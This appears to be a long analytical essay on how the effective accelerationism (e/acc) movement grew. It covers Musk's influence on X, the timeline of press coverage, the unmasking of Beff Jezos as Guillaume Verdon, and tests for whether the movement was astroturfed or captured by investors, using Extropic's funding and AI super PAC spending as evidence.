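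Even here, Musk was not the whole explanation. The researchers used a statistical method to find when Weidel's average views per post rose from about 140,000 to 790,000. They dated the rise to 16 December, four days before Musk's endorsement. Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a confidence vote in parliament on 16 December, and the approaching election could also have drawn readers to a politician's posts. As with Musk's purchase and ChatGPT, two plausible causes occurred at almost the same time.

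HIIG found no evidence that X had adjusted its algorithm in Weidel's favour, but could not rule it out because outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm. HIIG's records from before 10 January were also incomplete, and it could not tell how many of her new viewers were German. Her view counts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok did not rise comparably, which suggests that Musk's attention made her more prominent on X but not more popular everywhere.

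If Musk had reposted Verdon early on, we would expect a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with a sudden jump in views, relatively few retweets, and a burst of new followers. The e/acc posts that Know Your Meme collected up to March 2023 show no sign of this, and the site's editors would probably have noticed a post that Musk had shared. So he probably did not launch the movement with a repost. He could still have boosted it later in 2023, when there are fewer dated posts to check.

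The Berlin researchers explain that a repost by Musk shows the original post to his followers, whereas a mention requires them to look for it. A compliment alone would therefore have done less than a repost, and three emojis would presumably work more like a mention.

Graham and Andrejevic compared the reach of Musk's posts with that of posts by other prominent American political figures from January to October 2024, and found a jump in July, shortly after he endorsed Donald Trump. Views on Musk's posts rose by 138%, against 57% for the comparison accounts. His retweets rose by 238% against 152%, and his likes by 186% against 130%. His views were about 50% higher than they would have been if they had grown at the same rate as the other accounts' views.

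Graham and Andrejevic suspect, reasonably given what reportedly happened after the Super Bowl, that X altered its algorithm. But their estimate comes from a preprint based on limited data, and Musk's role in the presidential campaign is an obvious alternative explanation. He endorsed a candidate just after an assassination attempt on that candidate, and then became one of the campaign's most visible supporters. People had good reason to pay more attention to him than to a typical senator, even if the code hadn't changed. The jump in attention also came more than two years after the founders named e/acc and a year after its best-known investors had joined, so it can't explain how the movement started. It would matter to the movement's later growth only if Musk was using his extra reach to promote it.

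Musk backed Trump openly in the 2024 campaign. He gave more than $100 million to a political committee supporting Trump and handed out $1 million a day to selected registered voters. There is no record of him giving e/acc comparable support, though this doesn't rule out quiet donations.

Musk did not sponsor the movement just by owning the platform where its founders talked. Twitter Spaces was arguably a resource for them, but they were using it before he bought the company, and everyone else could use the platform too, including their opponents. For example, Axios reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. His thread, which described his safety concerns, got over 100 million views.

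### Free speech and provocative memes

Verdon believes that Musk's purchase helped, though not through the ranking. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people need freedom of speech on social media and that "thanks to Elon purchasing Twitter now X, we have that". He particularly wanted to be free to accuse the leading AI companies of supporting regulation that would shut out their competitors.

Being locked out of his first account gave him a personal reason to feel this way, but that was over a post about Covid. There is no sign that the old Twitter restricted e/acc's ideas. The founders announced the movement, published their principles and held their late-night Spaces under the previous owners, but they lacked listeners. A looser policy may have made them bolder, or reassured others who were nervous about joining.

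Another of Verdon's explanations is more convincing and doesn't depend on Musk. He told Fridman that the founders had been making "high memetic fitness packets of information", designed for platforms where algorithms decide what people see. "You get rewarded for polarization," he said, and described e/acc as "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem", supposedly so that a proper conversation could follow. He told Baker-White that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has "got to engineer it to be viral". Santiago Cortés noted that Verdon also told *Forbes* he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of Beff Jezos was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

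A ranking algorithm that promotes posts people react to will tend to promote skilful insults, whoever owns the platform. In the February 2023 data, Milli and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained more emotional posts and more attacks on the other side, although these were not necessarily the posts users said they preferred. E/acc's memes could benefit even if nobody at Twitter liked the movement or knew about it. Verdon thinks that in late 2021 and early 2022, before Musk arrived, the same mechanism was spreading the pessimism about technology that e/acc set out to oppose.

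Provocation alone can't explain why e/acc's memes later caught on, since they hardly spread in the summer of 2022. The ranking algorithm may have changed after Musk bought Twitter, but the larger audience that ChatGPT created is a more likely reason.

Part of this would be easy to check. Milli's data are available, so anyone could search the 63,400 accounts for the founders' names and see whether the founders appeared more often in the algorithmic feed. Efstratiou and colleagues had a record of every account that Musk replied to or retweeted between the purchase and the end of February 2023. Searching it for the founders' two names would show whether he replied to or retweeted them while the label was starting to spread.

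## When the press noticed, and what it reported

Business Insider appears to have published the first article about e/acc in a major news outlet on 28 July 2023, almost fourteen months after Swarthy coined the name on 31 May 2022. Andreessen had talked to the founders in a public Twitter Space about nine months after the naming, but no journalist seems to have reported it at the time. Many of the first articles were about the movement's rich supporters, which suggests that their endorsement made it news. But journalists had other reasons to be interested in 2023, and the dates rule out only some of those reasons.

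### Headlines about famous supporters

Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, covered e/acc before Business Insider did. Its entry counts the likes on a June 2022 post after ten months and on two October 2022 posts after six, so its editors were probably writing in April 2023. They described the naming, the founders' texts and the jokes, but mentioned no investors. The entry calls the platform "X" in one place, so someone must have edited it after July 2023 without adding Andreessen or Tan. E/acc could therefore attract outside coverage without help from billionaires, although Know Your Meme's bar for coverage was low, since its editors documented a joke with 200 likes.

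Newspapers and magazines needed a reason to write about e/acc, and its appeal to prominent people in tech gave them one. Business Insider's headline called e/acc an obscure theory that Andreessen had embraced. Six weeks later, The Irish Times presented it as the latest odd habit of "tech's elite", after fasting for 20 hours a day and planning bunkers, and reported that the label had begun "popping up in user profiles". After Andreessen published his manifesto in October, Fortune (2023) called it "effective-accelerationist", and Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* described e/acc as an "obscure online ideology" that he was invoking.

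Some early articles gave the founders more credit and made clear that the investors came later. The Information's headline on 7 October quoted someone calling the movement a cult and said it was taking over Silicon Valley. Gizmodo repeated the word "cult" in an article on Andreessen's manifesto, but treated the still anonymous Beff Jezos as the key figure. Ben's Bites, a newsletter, reported that e/acc began as an online community full of memes and had been attracting major technology figures "since this summer". Mother Jones traced the movement from a few anonymous accounts in 2022 to the manifesto.

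The journalists also drew on each other's coverage. FutureParty, another newsletter, quoted Business Insider's definition of e/acc as using technology and capitalism to bring about rapid social change. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, credited Business Insider with a similar definition. That definition fits the older accelerationism better than e/acc, whose founders wrote mostly about energy, growth and consciousness. So the number of articles overstates how many journalists had looked into the movement for themselves. On 30 December, Business Insider still said that e/acc's "exact origins remain unclear" (quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*, 2023), although Know Your Meme had worked out the dates months earlier.

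By December, some reporters had found ordinary supporters to write about. *The Automation Race*, a New York Times column by Roose that an Indian newspaper reprinted, began with hundreds of people, mostly young and mostly male, dancing in a San Francisco nightclub under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". The Free Press profiled Augustus Doricko, a 23-year-old whose six-person company seeds clouds to make rain. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, by Dodds for The Independent, opened in "the nightclubs and hacker houses of San Francisco".

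Part of this change may have a practical explanation. Malcolm Collins, who leads a movement to raise birth rates, told Dodds that he had looked for allies in e/acc and found no "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". A reporter in the summer of 2023 had few events to attend and no founder who would give a real name, but could easily check which investors had changed their profiles. The nightclub party in November gave reporters a crowd to describe.

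Famous names still appeared in headlines, sometimes with little justification. In Sifted, Tim Smith attributed the movement's vision to Andreessen. Mollman (2023) reported Verdon's opinions under the headline *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*.

### The dates

The table lists those of these articles with an exact or approximate date, along with a few others. Süddeutsche Zeitung's headline called AI the god of the Silicon Valley scene. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* argued that e/acc and effective altruism had nearly identical visions of the future. Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) predicted that readers would hear much more about e/acc, and El País wrote about the movement the next day.

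| Date | Publication | Subject of the headline or opening | Days since the naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2023 | Know Your Meme | The label and its memes | About 320 |
| 28 July 2023 | Business Insider | A theory Andreessen had embraced | 423 |
| 7 September 2023 | The Irish Times | "Tech's elite" | 464 |
| 7 October 2023 | The Information | A "cult" taking over Silicon Valley | 494 |
| 17 October 2023 | Fortune | Andreessen's manifesto | 504 |
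| 10 November 2023 | Süddeutsche Zeitung | A scene whose god is AI | 528 |
| 19 November 2023 | Lichtenberg in Fortune | Andreessen on Sam Altman's firing | 537 |
| 1 December 2023 | Forbes | Who Beff Jezos was | 549 |
| 10 December 2023 | Roose in The New York Times | A nightclub party | 558 |
| 14 December 2023 | Smith in Sifted | Andreessen's vision in Europe | 562 |
| 14 December 2023 | Truthdig | Altman's firing and return | 562 |
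| 19 December 2023 | The Free Press | The fight for control of OpenAI | 567 |
| 30 December 2023 | Mollman in Fortune | Bezos and Musk in space | 578 |
| 30 December 2023 | Business Insider | Humans replaced by AI | 578 |
| 5 January 2024 | Business Insider | An answer to negativity | 584 |
| 6 January 2024 | El País | "Accelerate or die" | 585 |
| 7 February 2024 | Dodds in The Independent | A split among AI designers | 617 |

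The listed articles appeared roughly three times as often after OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Five appeared in the 112 days before the firing, counting from Business Insider's first article, or one every 22 days. Eleven appeared in the 82 days after it, or one every seven or eight days. The list is incomplete, however, and adding the Vice and Gizmodo articles on the October manifesto would bring the earlier rate to one every 16 days, making the later rate about double.

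### Did the endorsements make it news?

Kevin Roose's December 2023 column in the New York Times gives the best evidence that investors helped draw the press's attention to e/acc. Roose first heard of the movement about a year earlier and dismissed it as "a fringe novelty". "A few months later", he writes, Andreessen and others began showing up in the founders' Twitter Spaces and saying that they believed in it too. So Roose knew about e/acc before the investors publicly joined, and he reconsidered it partly because of them.

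His account simplifies the sequence a little, since Andreessen spent the March Space asking whether his views counted as e/acc. Roose also waited nine months after that Space to publish. By then there had been a party, a crisis at OpenAI and the identification of Verdon, and he opened with the party. The endorsements may have changed his opinion of e/acc without being enough to prompt a column.

Contact with famous people doesn't seem to have been enough to prompt coverage from other reporters either. The Free Press dates Altman's joke to the founders, "you cannot outaccelerate me", to 2022. If that date is right, the head of OpenAI was joking with Beff Jezos at least seven months before the first major article. The Space with Andreessen took place 147 days before that article. Reporters responded when investors put the label in their public profiles, and enough of them had done so to suggest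 a trend.

Editors often put famous names on stories they would have run anyway, and the Bezos and Musk headline looks like an example. That explanation is less plausible for the coverage in July and September 2023. The movement's principles were already a year old by then and the main news was the investors' changed profiles, so without the investors there wouldn't have been much of a story.

### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the OpenAI crisis

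The OpenAI crisis happened after the first articles appeared, so it can't explain them. ChatGPT was released eight months before Business Insider's first article, the open letter calling for a pause came out about four months before, and AI leaders made a public statement on the "risk of extinction" about two months before. Any of these events could have contributed. The most recent wasn't necessarily the most important, because reporters may take months to start covering a subculture.

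These events probably also affected one another. ChatGPT made AI a subject for business desks and alarmed the people who signed the pause letter. The letter then gave opponents of restrictions a reason to speak publicly. Some investors adopted a label that stood for that opposition, and a reporter noticed. If this is roughly what happened, both ChatGPT and the endorsements were necessary for the July article, and neither can be singled out as its cause.

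There is some evidence that the argument over AI risk wasn't enough by itself to draw press attention to e/acc. In *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, Meyer (2023) reported on 7 June that the vast majority of Americans in a recent poll saw AI as an existential threat. He put this down to "a host of big names" telling them so, and described at least two other extreme positions competing for attention. Reporters therefore already had a reason to look for people who rejected the warnings, but the first major article on e/acc came seven weeks later, after famous people had adopted the label. Meyer's explanation also suggests that well-known people had spread fears about AI in much the same way. This evidence depends on how thorough the search for earlier articles was, since a passing mention of e/acc in a May article about something else would be easy to miss.

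Asparouhova argued in The New Atlantis that the AI safety debate doesn't explain why e/acc suddenly became popular. She may be right about why people joined, but the debate could still explain why reporters were interested.

The crisis at OpenAI better explains the later surge in coverage. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says that the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream with Altman's removal and return. Truthdig agrees that his return gave the movement "a burst of momentum". Supporters had linked the crisis to the movement almost immediately. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday, the day after the firing, and Jezos told followers to make sure that their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". The board had not clearly explained the firing in public, so Lichtenberg, writing that weekend, relied heavily on posts by Andreessen, Jezos and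 their allies.

Their explanation was probably wrong, or at least badly incomplete. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little part in the decision, and that the board mainly feared that Altman was centralising power and escaping oversight. E/acc seems to have got some of its best publicity from the dispute, even though the dispute wasn't really about e/acc. The Free Press did report one unnamed source's claim that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". But one source is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and employees could want their chief executive back without having any opinion about accelerationism.

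Even here, the dates don't establish a single cause for the coverage. Verdon was identified and a cabinet secretary criticized e/acc within about two weeks of Altman's return, and either event would have led to articles in a quieter month.

Weekly search figures for e/acc would help, because a jump in late July would point to the first article and a jump in late November to OpenAI. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of them. They would do little to separate the effect of the endorsements from that of the July article, since we don't know exactly when Andreessen and Tan changed their profiles. A comparison with a similar group of AI enthusiasts who had no famous supporters would be more informative. If reporters ignored that group throughout 2023, the case that the endorsements attracted the press would be much stronger.

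### How reporters identified Verdon

Four weeks after *Forbes* named him, Verdon described the experience on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had avoided publicly linking his name, his company and the Jezos account, a habit of secrecy he said he learned at Alphabet's X.

By his account, one reporter approached him on a Thursday with only part of the story, and the magazine's journalists then pooled their notes. They compared recordings of his talks with the voice of Jezos in the Twitter Spaces conversations that had built the movement's first audience, and forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. He says the reporters also went through filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and looked at his private Facebook account.

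They also contacted his investors, who asked him what he was going to do. Verdon found this "pretty scary", because investors are the closest thing a start-up founder has to a boss. He decided to get ahead of the story, so he disclosed the company and announced that he was Beff Jezos "because they had me cornered".

The magazine justified revealing his identity as a matter of public interest. Verdon took this to be about his follower count, and asked where the line was. He would have had a point if that had been the only reason, but he also believed that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of them, and some of the industry's best-known investors had adopted his label. By December 2023 he was an anonymous critic of powerful companies, which gave him a good claim to privacy, but he was also a leader with powerful followers, which weakened that claim.

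He told Fridman that this was how "the traditional apparatus" pressures anyone who starts "an uprising against the incumbents". But if reporters had ignored the movement until investors joined it, the investors' support was part of why anyone wanted to know who he was.

### What the publicity did for the movement

Verdon feared that people would now know where to apply pressure to silence him, but in the following weeks he had more opportunities to speak. Mollman wrote at the end of December that Verdon had been speaking "on podcasts and elsewhere openly as himself", and Joe Lonsdale interviewed him under his own name. He also gained followers and announced new funding for his company. Roose thought identifying Verdon had taken away some of e/acc's mystique without dampening its supporters' enthusiasm.

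The main news in Mollman's article was that Verdon had said "I'm for billionaires" on Fridman's podcast the day before. He compared their influence to "proof-of-stake voting", a reference to cryptocurrency systems in which people who commit more coins have more say. The article shows how Verdon's standing had changed, because a month earlier a business magazine would have been much less likely to build an article around the opinions of an anonymous meme account.

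It is harder to say how many people joined because of the coverage. The Free Press reported in December that the founders' Spaces drew up to 10,000 listeners, but it did not say when the audience had grown. At least one active supporter, the AI engineer Rohan Pandey, found e/acc before the press covered it. He told Dodds that he first came across it in May or June 2023, and he later organised a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors.

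The most senior official to respond was Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December 2023. The Free Press quotes her as saying, "Effective acceleration, we can't embrace that with AI. It's too dangerous." She added that "you can't break things" with AI, an allusion to the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things".

Raimondo got the name slightly wrong, so she may have been responding to a phrase in the news rather than anything the founders had written. Roose wrote more broadly that officials in Washington were warning about e/acc's growing influence, which supporters took as proof that "they had trolled the right people". Her quoted words are about the danger of moving fast, not e/acc's influence. The Free Press treated her speech as a sign of e/acc's weakness in Washington, where its reporter thought effective altruists dominated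 discussions of AI policy. A cabinet member was warning against e/acc eighteen months after four accounts had made up the name on Twitter, but there is no sign that the movement had yet changed any government policy.

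## Who paid: the test for astroturfing

If e/acc was astroturf, somebody secretly organised or paid for it and passed it off as spontaneous. A billionaire's public endorsement isn't secret, and quietly investing in a founder's computer company isn't the same as funding the movement. The journalists and critics who wrote about e/acc in 2023 and 2024 appear to have reported no hidden sponsor, paid posters or scripts. They did identify the founder's investors, some of whom were also among the movement's best-known supporters, which makes their investments harder to dismiss as evidence of sponsorship.

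### Looking for a hidden sponsor

The most thorough check on record is the *Forbes* investigation that identified Verdon, which he says covered securities filings and his investors. A patron secretly paying for the Beff Jezos account would have made a much better story than a physicist with a start-up, so the magazine would probably have reported one if it had found one. This is decent evidence that Verdon had no secret patron, but the reporters were trying to establish who he was and may not have looked very hard for anyone paying him to post.

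The press has checked the finances of at most one of the four founders, so its reporting is no evidence about the other three. Nobody can examine bayeslord's finances without knowing bayeslord's name, and swarthy and jayden seem to have had even less scrutiny.

Nobody appears to have searched e/acc accounts for the kind of identical, simultaneous posts that exposed astroturfing by South Korea's secret service. But Verdon and bayeslord contradicted each other in public about their own strategy, which counts against the idea that they were following a script.

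Malcolm Collins, who looked for allies in e/acc, found no conferences or foundations. Someone must have paid for later events, and it would be useful to know who funded the San Francisco nightclub party in November 2023. But a company that hired the room under its own name would be an open sponsor rather than a hidden one, and the movement was already about eighteen months old by then.

E/acc also needed very little money in 2022. Twitter accounts, Spaces and Substack newsletters were free, so the founders mainly had to contribute their time. The lack of a known budget is therefore weaker evidence of a grassroots origin than it seems, since a secretly sponsored e/acc wouldn't have needed much money either.

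### The Alliance for the Future

The nearest thing e/acc had to a formal organisation was the Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that started in early 2024 to oppose what it saw as panic about AI. Its *About Us* page lists Verdon as a board member and describes him as a founder of the movement. The other board members are the chairman, Perry Metzger, who runs an AI start-up, and Jon Askonas, a politics professor. Brian Chau, the first executive director, now appears under "Alumni", and the page lists no successor.

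Chau kept some distance from e/acc, which he thought was much broader in scope than his own practical organisation. But Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau*, a hostile investigation of his remarks about race and women, called the Alliance "closely linked" to the movement. It also accused the group of making false claims in a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI, but made no allegation about the group's funding.

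In its founding manifesto, the Alliance for the Future promised to be "the voice of ordinary users, builders, and founders" against a "well-funded opposition". It asked for donations in the manifesto but named no donors. The Alliance is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby and does not have to tell the public who funds it. A search for its tax filings found none. This may only mean that it raised very little, because the smallest nonprofits only have to send the tax authorities a short electronic notice.

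The Alliance claims to speak for ordinary people and doesn't reveal its funders. From outside, an astroturf group would look like this, but so would a small, sincere group with a few modest donors. If one AI company turned out to have paid for most of the Alliance, it would be fair to call the Alliance astroturfing, but not e/acc, which had already existed for nearly two years when the Alliance appeared.

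### Extropic's investors

In 2022, around the time of the e/acc manifesto, Verdon founded Extropic to build computers for AI that use random physical noise, which ordinary chips spend energy suppressing. On 4 December 2023, three days after *Forbes* named him, Extropic (2023) announced a $14.1 million seed round. Steve Jang and the venture firm Kindred Ventures led it, and firms including Buckley Ventures, HOF Capital, OSS Capital and Valor Equity Partners took part.

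SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023) gave the same amount and lead investor that day. It credited part of its account to the company, so it adds little independent confirmation. A better check would be the notice that American start-ups normally file with the securities regulator after selling shares. The notice also gives the date of the first sale, which matters because the announcement came after the investment. Reporters had contacted Verdon's investors before the *Forbes* article appeared, so at least some had backed him while Beff Jezos was still anonymous.

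Extropic's list of individual investors includes Amjad Masad of Replit, Garry Tan of Y Combinator and Chris Prucha of Notion. Neither Andreessen nor his firm appears on the list, but it is incomplete, ending with "many more on board".

This is the strongest financial link between the movement's founders and its prominent supporters, but how bad it looks depends on dates that nobody has published. If Tan invested before adopting the label, he was promoting a movement whose leading voice ran a company he partly owned, and his readers had no way of knowing. If he adopted the label first, he may simply have liked the founder's ideas and then backed his company. The same goes for Masad, who may or may not have been an investor when he joined Verdon in the Space with Andreessen.

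Even the worse version involves a concealed interest, not a concealed sponsor. An investor gets shares, which pay off only if the company becomes valuable, while a sponsor of advocacy gets posts. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the deal would still have made sense if Verdon had deleted his account the next day, and it plausibly would have. He had led quantum computing work at Alphabet's X, his chief technology officer had developed hardware at Google, and his principal architect had helped plan quantum computers for Amazon and IBM. Their machine might never work, but venture capitalists often take that kind of risk. The investors also had no good reason to pay $14.1 million for memes that Verdon was apparently making for free.

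The distinction isn't absolute. Extropic presumably paid Verdon a salary, and a movement needs its leaders' time more than almost anything else. His investors also had some power over him. There is no sign that any of them used it to influence his posts, but a founder can usually guess what his backers like without being told.

Verdon's reputation and Extropic's prospects could help each other. The funding announcement used the movement's language, calling the round a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine". Both the company and the philosophy drew on thermodynamics, and Verdon described "a synergy between my two identities" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. An investor who admired Beff Jezos could expect him to attract good engineers and a lot of free publicity. The company also helped the movement, because someone who tells engineers to quit their jobs and build things is more persuasive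 if he has done it himself. Lighter regulation of AI would presumably also increase demand for computing, which would give Extropic a bigger market.

Before December 2023, though, the account was poor advertising for Verdon's company. Its readers didn't know he was behind it, so his posts couldn't lead them to apply for a job there or invest. Any benefit had to come through people who knew he ran the account. Verdon recalls his investors warning him that "this is going to come out", which suggests that some of them already knew, although the reporters may have just told them.

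### What Verdon says he spent

There is no public documentation for Verdon's story that he sold his car, moved in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. He told it after Fridman had speculated about someone starting a revolution from a basement with an army of bots, and he may have adjusted the story to fit.

The story is still believable. An engineer at Alphabet could save that much, and Verdon reportedly also had money from a side business in NFTs, a type of digital collectible. If a secret patron had been funding him generously, he would have had little need to sell his car. But the processors were for Extropic, the company he was starting, so even if every detail is true, the story is mostly about how he financed the company before investors arrived. It gives no indication that he or anyone else was funding the movement.

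### What openly paid advocacy looks like

Some of the same investors did later pay for pro-AI politics, publicly and on a very different scale. In August 2025 they helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in the autumn of 2026 that he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

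Leading the Future (2026) reported in a public filing to the Federal Election Commission that its lead committee had received $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million by the end of 2025. Reporters had put its funding at around $100 million at its launch, so part of that total had probably been pledged but not yet paid. Citation Needed later counted $75.1 million raised across the network's four committees, which let it support candidates in both parties. The network shares a strategist with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and copied its design.

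The network mostly used the ordinary methods of electoral politics. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI law and was running for Congress. Public First, a rival network heavily backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him, and he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the two networks' combined spending on the primaries at $50.7 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) put the total for AI super PACs over the whole election cycle at $79 million. Nobody has found any money behind e/acc in its first year.

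Even this open campaign was partly hidden from outsiders. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group is a 501(c)(4), like the Alliance for the Future, so it doesn't have to disclose its donors. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

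AI safety groups do some of this too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First's nonprofit for obscuring its funders, and called the practice "even more striking" in comparison with Leading the Future, whose main backers were known. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors on both sides had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

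An advertisement from a named group is not astroturfing, even if the group's donors are secret, because viewers can tell that an organisation paid for it. But if such a group paid influencers to praise AI on their own accounts, and the influencers presented the praise as their own idea, the posts would meet the strict definition.

Several people with links to e/acc supported Leading the Future. Andreessen was one of its largest donors. Fortune (2025) named Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity among the group's first backers. Lonsdale had interviewed Verdon, and Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had invested in Extropic. Verdon and bayeslord are not among the chief donors in Stan's and Citation Needed's accounts, though those accounts wouldn't show a small gift or unpaid advice.

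Andreessen's openness about his political funding in 2025 is little evidence of what he or anyone else might have done for e/acc three years earlier. Super PACs have to report their donors by law, but someone who privately gave money to the writer of a political meme account in 2022 would not have had to file anything.

### How much the missing evidence is worth

If journalists have found no hidden sponsor, that is stronger evidence against one who paid dozens of posters than against one who paid a single writer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of every 1,000 movements like e/acc have a hidden sponsor. If each sponsor pays dozens of posters, who must all keep quiet, journalists might eventually expose 80 of the 100. That leaves 20 fakes among 920 unexposed movements, so the chance that an unexposed movement is fake falls from 10% to about 2%. If each sponsor pays only one writer,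 journalists might expose just 20 of the 100. That leaves 80 fakes among 980 unexposed movements, and the chance falls only to about 8%.

Years without an exposure are therefore good evidence against a large covert campaign for e/acc, but weak evidence against a private arrangement with one founder. The chance of exposure may be lower than in either example, because some of the investors and their friends used group chats with disappearing messages, and private companies don't have to publish their shareholders' names. On the other hand, e/acc had many articulate opponents who would have been eager to find someone paying for it.

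The timing makes a secret patron even less likely. In the summer of 2022 e/acc's posts were getting a few hundred likes at best, so a patron who was paying for attention would have had little reason to continue. A secret arrangement is easier to imagine in 2023, when famous investors were taking notice. Sponsorship from the movement's second year would be a serious charge, but it wouldn't mean that the sponsor had invented e/acc. Extropic's shareholder records, with dates, would largely settle the question for Verdon. Investigating bayeslord's funding would first require knowing bayeslord's real name.

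## Whose aims prevailed: the test for elite capture

Investors could have taken over e/acc without paying its founders anything. Elite capture happens when powerful latecomers come to steer a movement or take most of its benefits, so its aims, its spokesmen, or its beneficiaries have to change after they arrive. E/acc's aims changed less than one might expect, because the founders praised capitalism and opposed regulation before any investor joined. But Andreessen became its best-known spokesman, and investors and company heads, rather than the founders, later had influence with the president.

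### The founders' aims and Andreessen's

The table compares what the founders wrote and said up to March 2023 with Andreessen's manifesto and with the investors' later politics.

| Subject | Founders, July 2022 to March 2023 | Manifesto, October 2023 | Investors' politics, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and cosmic growth | Follow the "will of the universe" by capturing more energy | More energy and life "in the stars", without the thermodynamics | No visible role |
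| Open AI models | Absent in 2022, prominent by March 2023 | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Large incumbents | Hostile to OpenAI and other big laboratories | Hostile to "monopolies" and "cartels" in general | On the same side as OpenAI's president and Meta's chief executive |
| Regulation | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed, especially to state AI laws |
| Markets | Capitalism is "a form of intelligence" | The market economy is "a form of intelligence" | Fewer rules for AI companies |

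The founders' argument from physics changed most in Andreessen's version. Jezos and bayeslord wanted civilisation to use more energy because they thought thermodynamics favours whatever uses more. Andreessen wants everyone to have as much energy as people in rich countries, and then a thousand times more, but his reason is that people with more energy live better. The founders also had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and expected later generations to find a human-centred future as quaint as an Earth-centred universe. Andreessen calls people "the ultimate resource" and wants many more of them.

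As an investor trying to influence laws, Andreessen had good reason to drop e/acc's ideas about replacing humans, but the founders also came to disown the cruder versions of those ideas. Andreessen was discussing e/acc's thermodynamics on a podcast by August 2025, so he probably wasn't trying to strip the movement of its physics.

The founders' 2022 *Notes* does not mention open AI models, which anyone can download and alter. Eight months later, such models took up a good part of the Space with Andreessen, according to the rough transcript on diyhpl.us. Bayeslord argued that if a few companies keep powerful models to themselves while everyone else's defences stay weak, a criminal has a lot to gain from building one. Bayeslord thought that spreading the models widely would let people adapt to each new ability as it arrived. Verdon argued that finding good AI designs means trying many variations,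 so he expected millions of teams to beat "200 researchers in SF". He predicted that OpenAI would attract customers with low prices and later raise prices or let quality slip, and that people would then move to models they could run themselves.

The *Notes* don't include a commitment to open AI, which weakens the claim that investors diluted a founding one. The subject most likely came up because Meta's LLaMA model leaked that day, and Masad, whose company wanted an open model to build on, argued for openness as hard as anyone. Andreessen then left it out of his manifesto. The omission may not mean much, because he had spoken in the Space of a "rebel alliance" unlocking AI models, and an essay on technology as a whole doesn't have to cover every dispute within AI.

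The founders' hostility to large AI companies is a more promising test, because we can tell capture from alliance only where the two groups want different things. Verdon told the Space that technologists had a responsibility to spread the ownership of computing power, which would reduce the advantage of those who own giant central computers. He was building a computer company, so he was also promoting his business. Truthdig quotes him describing e/acc's kind of altruism as "placing economic power and agency in the hands of the meek". By 2025 Andreessen was funding the super PAC network Leading the Future alongside Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the large AI companies.

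If the founders still regarded OpenAI as an opponent when their richest supporter allied with its president, the supporter's preference prevailed over theirs. But part of their complaint was that leading AI companies wanted the government to restrict AI, and Sam Altman argued for regulation in 2023. The founders could support a campaign for light regulation whoever else paid for it. In that case, OpenAI's president had moved towards e/acc, and the alliance was not elite capture.

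### Was there anything to capture?

The general reply to the charge of capture is that the founders had already written a philosophy that suited venture capitalists very well, without any known help from one. They were arguing for deregulation in July 2022, when e/acc had no known wealthy supporters. In the March Space, Verdon told engineers that the "techno-capital machine" would reward them for making useful things, and cited Elon Musk as an example. Bayeslord worried about proposals to license AI training and control the chips it needs.

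This answers the question of aims well, but not the question of who spoke for the movement. By the end of 2023, European entrepreneurs were explaining e/acc to Smith by talking about Andreessen. Peadar Coyle, who co-founded the London company AudioStack, said that part of the appeal of Andreessen's manifesto was that its author was "a very famous tech luminary". Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, used the same manifesto to explain what effective accelerationists believe. Anyone who first heard of e/acc that autumn had a good chance of hearing Andreessen's version.

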